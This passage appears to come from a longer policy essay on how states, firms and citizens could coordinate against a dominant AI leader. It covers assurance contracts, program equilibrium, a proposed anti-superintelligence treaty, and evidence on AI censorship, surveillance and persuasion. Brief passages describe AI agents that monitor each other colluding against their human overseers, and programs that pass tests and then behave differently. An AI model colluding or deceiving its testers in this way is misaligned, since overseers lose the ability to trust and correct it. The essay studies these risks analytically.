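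Suppose the home government offers such a contract to nine named holders. It takes effect only if all nine sign. If any of them refuses, the government pays 2 to each holder that signed. The table shows what a holder gains compared with letting the leader win.

| What the other eight do | The holder signs an ordinary assurance contract | The holder signs a dominant assurance contract | The holder refuses |
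|---|---|---|---|
| All sign | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| At least one refuses | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Under the dominant contract, each holder does better by signing, whatever the others do. If every holder understands this, all nine sign and the government pays no bonuses. The most it could pay is 16, if eight sign and one refuses.

The leader could still stop this contract by paying one holder slightly more than 90 to refuse. The government could name the other three holders as reserves, so the leader would have to pay four holders to refuse. But each of the original nine might then refuse, hoping a reserve would take its place.

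The leader might also punish holders just for signing. If signing cost a holder 5 in lost contracts, a bonus of 2 would not cover the loss. The government could raise the bonus, or a trusted third party could keep the signatures secret until the ninth holder signed.

Contracts about money are also much easier to enforce than contracts about sanctions, because a court can make a company pay what it pledged but cannot reliably make a government impose an embargo.

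### Programs that read each other's code

AI agents might be able to make commitments that don't need a court to enforce them. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to boycott the leader. If both do, each gets a payoff of 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Whatever the other does, each firm is better off not boycotting, so neither boycotts.

Now suppose each firm hands the decision to a program that can read the other firm's program first. The simplest useful program boycotts only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If both firms submit it, both boycott and get 3. If one firm switched to a different program, the other firm's program would not boycott, and the firm that switched would get at most 1. Neither firm therefore gains by changing its program, a situation the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a *program equilibrium*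 in 2004.

Requiring an exact copy is fragile, because two programs that behave identically may differ by a single character. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible program, which cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. A program that never cooperates can't exploit it. Earlier researchers showed that two copies of this program do cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each needs proof about the other.

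Reading an opponent's code has been harder in practice than in theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) notes that in a 2013 tournament, the most successful programs ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was unreliable. Language models may make this easier. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that the models could write programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it.

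All of this assumes that each firm runs the program it shows. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without the other being able to tell, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the example, neither firm would boycott.

Detection doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose a firm shows the boycotting program but runs another, and the other firm's program has some chance of noticing. The cheating firm gets 1 if it is caught and 4 if it isn't. Cheating is worse than cooperating if the chance of detection is more than a third. If the leader offered enough to raise the reward for successful cheating from 4 to 10, the chance of detection would have to be above about 78%.

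Testing a program from outside may not establish how it will act, because it could pass every test and then behave differently. Guarantee processors could help by proving which code a chip was running. Other parties would also need proof that this code controlled the decision, because a government could run the program it had shown and then overrule it. Program equilibrium is therefore most useful for actions that software carries out itself, such as releasing money from a shared fund or renewing a chip's licence.

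Duclaux and colleagues mainly worry that AI agents people use to check one another might cooperate against those people. In their experiments, agents cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. Holders that let their agents read each other's code would have to watch for this.

### An agreement that starts at 20%

One proposed treaty among middle powers would work as an assurance contract. It aims to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world GDP and world population, so countries could sign early without having to confront a superpower while the group was still small.

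The population condition is harder for rich countries to meet. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together produce more than a fifth of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions, so India could be the decisive member.

Once in force, the treaty would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. It would set red lines for dangerous AI research and attach a penalty to each, with penalties rising from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

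All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so none would have to face the target's retaliation alone. The target would know the penalties in advance. The red lines would also give members an agreed moment to act, which they would otherwise lack against a leader that grows slowly.

The proposal leaves verification to a separate set of rules, such as those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. Countries are meant to join to escape the trade restrictions, which would hurt more as the group grew. Eventually each superpower might prefer joining to being the last one outside.

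A member that left after the treaty took effect would face those restrictions itself. How much this would deter it depends on whom it trades with. Suppose a country wants only to lose as few exports as possible, and sends 40% of them to other members and 10% to the leader. If the leader retaliates by blocking its exports, the country loses 10% of them by staying and 40% by leaving, so it stays. If the shares are reversed, it leaves. Most EU countries are in the first position, but Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States, is in the second.

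The restrictions would deter members least just after the treaty took effect, when the group might have only 20% of world output, compared with about a quarter for the United States. The United States could also retaliate against one member at a time and offer others exemptions, which would undermine the idea of sharing the burden. The drafters accepted this criticism, said the first version did not address it, and suggested that very heavy penalties for leaving might help. But they thought the group would hold together mainly because its governments believed superintelligence would be disastrous for them.

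A government that believed this would be harder to buy off, but voters may replace it. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement describes a process for orderly withdrawal, which makes signing less daunting but also lets a new government leave legally.

Members could discourage one another from leaving by posting bonds, or by compensating whichever member the leader punished. In the example above, the country that sells 40% of its exports to the leader would stay if the others covered more than 30 of the 40 units it lost. Members could also use the chip licences on each other, so that one that broke the sanctions would automatically lose some of its computing power, without any government having to decide to punish an ally. But if every member had to approve each renewal, the leader could block renewals for the whole group by winning over one of them. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring only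 a supermajority, which would prevent this.

The drafters also accept that the treaty must come early. Once a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach, it might tolerate even complete isolation for a while. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the precedents for the treaty's trade restrictions, opened for signature in January 1993 but did not take effect until April 1997. AI mediators might shorten the drafting, but national parliaments would still have to ratify the result, and the twelve holders have only a year.

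## Whether AI helps the many or the powerful more to coordinate

An AI leader can use the same negotiation and commitment tools as the coalition against it, and it starts with fewer people to coordinate. Because *n* parties form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, three executives who run a company have three relationships to manage among themselves, while the twelve holders have 66.

This suggests that easier communication helps large groups more. Suppose each member of a group gains 5 units of benefit from working together, and every pair of members must maintain a relationship. If each relationship uses up 1 unit, the largest group that breaks even has 11 members, so the twelve holders fail. If AI reduces this to 0.1 units, a group of 101 breaks even. The three executives could have worked together in either case.

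Members of large groups rarely deal with each other in pairs, however. Twelve holders that work through one mediator need only 12 relationships, so they have less to gain from AI than the formula implies.

The argument also leaves out the relationships between a ruler and everyone else. A ruler needs 12 relationships to watch, threaten or bribe 12 holders separately. Doing the same to 50 million citizens takes 50 million relationships, which used to require an enormous staff. AI makes these relationships easier to maintain too.

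### How a social network helped Russian protesters

The best evidence that AI could help the many coordinate comes from an older technology, social media. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied VK, Russia's largest social network, during the December 2011 protests against electoral fraud. Cities with heavy social media use may differ from others in other ways, so the economists looked for a cause of VK use unrelated to politics. Pavel Durov had launched VK in 2006 among students at Saint Petersburg State University, where he studied, and it spread early to their home cities. The economists compared cities that had sent many students to the university while Durov was a student with cities that had sent many a few years earlier or later.

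"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence from Russia" estimates that 10% more users of the social network VK in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK seems to have helped people who were already unhappy with the government to organise, rather than making people angrier, since it also increased the ruling party's share of the vote. Its effect was greater in larger cities, where organising is harder, and appeared only once enough people used it. Larger cities also had fewer protests when their users were more divided between VK and Facebook. AI holders could have a similar problem if their agents ran on systems that didn't work together.

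The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In their *Online Corrigendum* (2023), the economists reported using wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities. With the correct straight-line distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg, the students' home cities barely predicted VK use, so the method no longer worked. It worked again with driving distances, which are a sensible measure of how hard travel was for students, but the economists chose them after seeing the problem. An ordinary comparison of cities gives a much smaller effect, about 0.7 percentage points for 10% more users.

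Social media has also helped protesters outside Russia. *Facebook Causes Protests* (2021) found that Facebook increased protest across many countries, most strongly in those with very low or very high political accountability.

### Censorship and facial recognition

Rulers have learned to target coordination among citizens. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones were removed. Censors targeted posts that could encourage people to act together, whatever opinion the posts expressed. Harsh criticism of the government did not make a post more likely to be removed. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013) quotes the researchers' conclusion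 that "The Chinese people are individually free but collectively in chains."

According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, censors removed about 80% of posts about collective action events, including posts that supported the government, compared with about 10% of posts on other topics. *Dilemma of Criticism* argues that the aim of preventing collective action can't explain all of the censors' decisions, but accepts that the evidence for this motive is growing.

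*Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship* (King, 2014) estimated that about 200,000 people did this censorship by hand, in government and inside social media companies. A language model could read the same posts far more cheaply, without human censors who might leak their instructions to a journalist.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence about AI by combining news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of local governments' purchases of facial recognition. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest.

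It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that makes unrest more likely had less effect where police already had more AI. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, or by about half when police had also bought cameras. Neither cameras without AI nor AI bought by other public bodies made a clear difference.

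The estimate for AI alone is only moderately precise, and places with more police AI may differ in ways the study missed. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. But the systems in their data could do little more than recognise faces, and a ruler who could also read everyone's messages would probably find organisers earlier. In a global game of regime change, even a small increase in the personal risk of joining a revolt can stop it.

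### Persuasion and fake supporters

AI could also help a ruler talk to each opponent individually. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. Tailoring its arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect, typically less than one percentage point.

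Francesco Salvi and colleagues found more benefit from tailoring arguments to the opponent in a 2025 experiment with 900 people. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than in a debate between two people. Without those facts, it had no significant advantage over a human.

Neither experiment tested threats or payments, which probably depend more on personal information than arguments do. A leader who knows which supplier is short of cash, or which official has a sick child, can choose a cheaper offer or a more frightening threat. Both sides can use ordinary persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues made even a small open model highly persuasive, so a coalition wouldn't need a frontier system for this.

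Fake accounts can also influence what people expect of each other. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operation had used Claude to run more than 100 political accounts on Facebook and X, including deciding when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had compiled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and was developing realistic AI personas. The documents are better evidence of what the company wanted to do than of what it achieved.

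There is little sign so far that such accounts change many minds, but they could hurt a resistance movement without doing so. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warn that large numbers of coordinated AI accounts could create a false impression of consensus. A citizen who would join once a third of the country opposed the ruler may stay home if most of the accounts they see are loyal.

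AI personas could also join the resistance and report on it. If 1% of a group's members are informers, a group of 12 has an 11% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. If AI raised the share to 5%, the chances would be 46% and over 99%. Organisers might then need to meet new members in person to check that they were real, so each relationship would again take more effort to build.

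### Ruling without people's help

Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can delay, and workers can strike, but a ruler might replace them all with obedient AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government hurriedly buys military robots during an international crisis. The robots' developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots follow some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

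AI can cause a strike to fail without replacing everyone. Suppose a government would have to give in if 30% of the work it depends on stopped.

| Share of the work that people do | Share of workers who must strike |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 100% |
| Less than 30% | Even a total strike fails |

At first, each worker who remains becomes more important. If a few hundred engineers keep a ruler's AI running, their refusal could do more damage than a strike by a million others. But a few hundred people are much easier to watch or bribe than a million.

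Hadshar told Qureshi that governments might stop caring about citizens once their revenue came from the AI sector instead of taxes on people's wages, as has happened in some autocracies with oil. A tax strike wouldn't hurt such a government. Even the ruler's supporters might lose their influence, because the ruler could replace them after the takeover.

Fully replacing people would require far better AI and robots than Forethought's researchers had seen in 2025. Robots also need factories, repairs and electricity, which still depend on people. But partial replacement has begun. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol.

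### When mobilising becomes too easy

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci describes a less obvious danger in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). Before the internet, a movement had to build an organisation to hold a large protest. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, food and sound equipment for about 250,000 people. This work taught them to make decisions together and showed politicians that they could do other difficult things, such as win elections.

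Social media lets people skip much of this work. In 2013 a protest over Istanbul's Gezi Park grew within days into a national movement. When the government offered to talk, the protesters had no agreed way to choose representatives or decide whether to accept an offer. Tufekci argues that movements like this often can't change tactics or bargain after their first success.

The record of recent protests is consistent with her argument. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth calculated in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that the success rate of nonviolent revolutions fell from 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% after 2010, although there were more of them. But governments also became better at repression in those years, and the two causes can't be separated using these figures alone.

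Nepal is a partial counterexample, because protesters there found a way to bargain, but only after the government had collapsed. In September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms, and the protests that followed brought down the prime minister within a week. Young people then debated and voted on an interim leader in a group of more than 100,000 members on the chat service Discord. Their choice, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office after talks that also involved the president and the army.

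An AI mediator could help with the problem Tufekci describes, but AI could also make it worse. If an AI agent writes the leaflets and books the buses, the members don't learn whom they can rely on. A leader facing such a movement could wait for its members to lose interest. The problem matters much less for states and companies, which already have people with the authority to negotiate and sign agreements.

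### Who controls the channel

VK helped protesters in 2011 partly because Durov, who ran it, refused when Russia's security service asked him that December to block opposition groups. He left the company in 2014, and it came under the control of businesses close to the Kremlin. In *Social media and protest participation* (2023), Enikolopov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply elsewhere, because the protests surprised the Russian government, which had no time to prepare.

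A private company can also close a channel that protesters use without meaning to take sides. In November 2022 Apple limited an iPhone feature in China that protesters had used to share leaflets with strangers nearby. Apple later extended the limit to other countries and said it was meant to reduce spam.

An AI assistant gives its provider more power than a messaging service does. People can encrypt messages so that only the recipient can read them, but an assistant normally has to read a plan to improve it. A leader whose computers run the assistant could also instruct it to give bad advice.

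Resisters can avoid this by running open-weight models on their own machines, but the best ones need expensive hardware. A ministry can run one in a guarded data centre, while a student group will probably have to use a much smaller model on a laptop, which the police can seize. The small model can still translate, summarise and draft, which is much of an organiser's work.

Activists have used AI successfully where the police couldn't easily stop them. In 2024 Kenyan programmers built chatbots that explained an unpopular tax bill. The president withdrew the bill after mass protests, though it is unclear how much the chatbots contributed. In 2025 Dominick Skinner, an activist living in the Netherlands, used AI to reconstruct the faces of masked US immigration agents from videos. He estimated that he and his volunteers had identified at least 20 agents, though such methods can misidentify people.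 Skinner would have taken a greater risk if he had lived in the United States.

Open models are just as available to governments. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were developing a tool to monitor social media for protests in Western countries. The users said it would send reports to Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama, so banning the accounts could not shut it down.

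### Which actors gain

AI helps resisters most when they are outside the leader's reach, already have organisations that can make decisions, and can run AI that the leader can't read.

| Resisters | Whom AI probably helps more | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| States outside the leader's control | The resisters | They can negotiate through private AI and have officials who can sign agreements |
| Firms with their own AI or an independent supplier | The resisters, slightly | They can plan in private, but the leader can still offer each a separate deal |
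| Firms that rely on the leader's AI | The leader | It may be able to see their plans and can cut them off |
| Citizens of a country with free media and courts | The resisters in short campaigns, with long ones uncertain | They can mobilise quickly but may be unable to bargain |
| Citizens under a ruler's surveillance | The ruler | Police can find organisers before others join them |
| The leader's soldiers, officials and employees | The leader, increasingly | AI can take over the work they might refuse to do |

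These are judgments rather than measurements. The fifth row has the strongest evidence, though most of it comes from one country. Nobody has yet observed a coalition of states using AI to resist an AI leader.

The cost-per-relationship argument therefore applies best to citizens, whose coordination matters least. Making relationships easier to maintain would help millions of citizens far more than a dozen states, which already have diplomats and secure telephones. But citizens are also the easiest to watch and the first to lose their influence if AI replaces their labour.

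States outside the leader's control could reduce this disadvantage by giving citizens under that control encrypted tools and access to independent AI. They could also publish evidence that the leader's censors would remove. The leader would probably call this foreign interference and might punish people who accepted the help, so the help would work best if the tools had many ordinary uses.

In the example of the twelve, five holders rent nothing from the leader and can plan privately with their own AI. A coalition needs nine members to outweigh the leader, so the five must recruit at least four of the seven that do rent from it. Those seven rent only part of their AI, and they would be wise to move any discussion of the coalition to the part they don't rent before they reply to the five.
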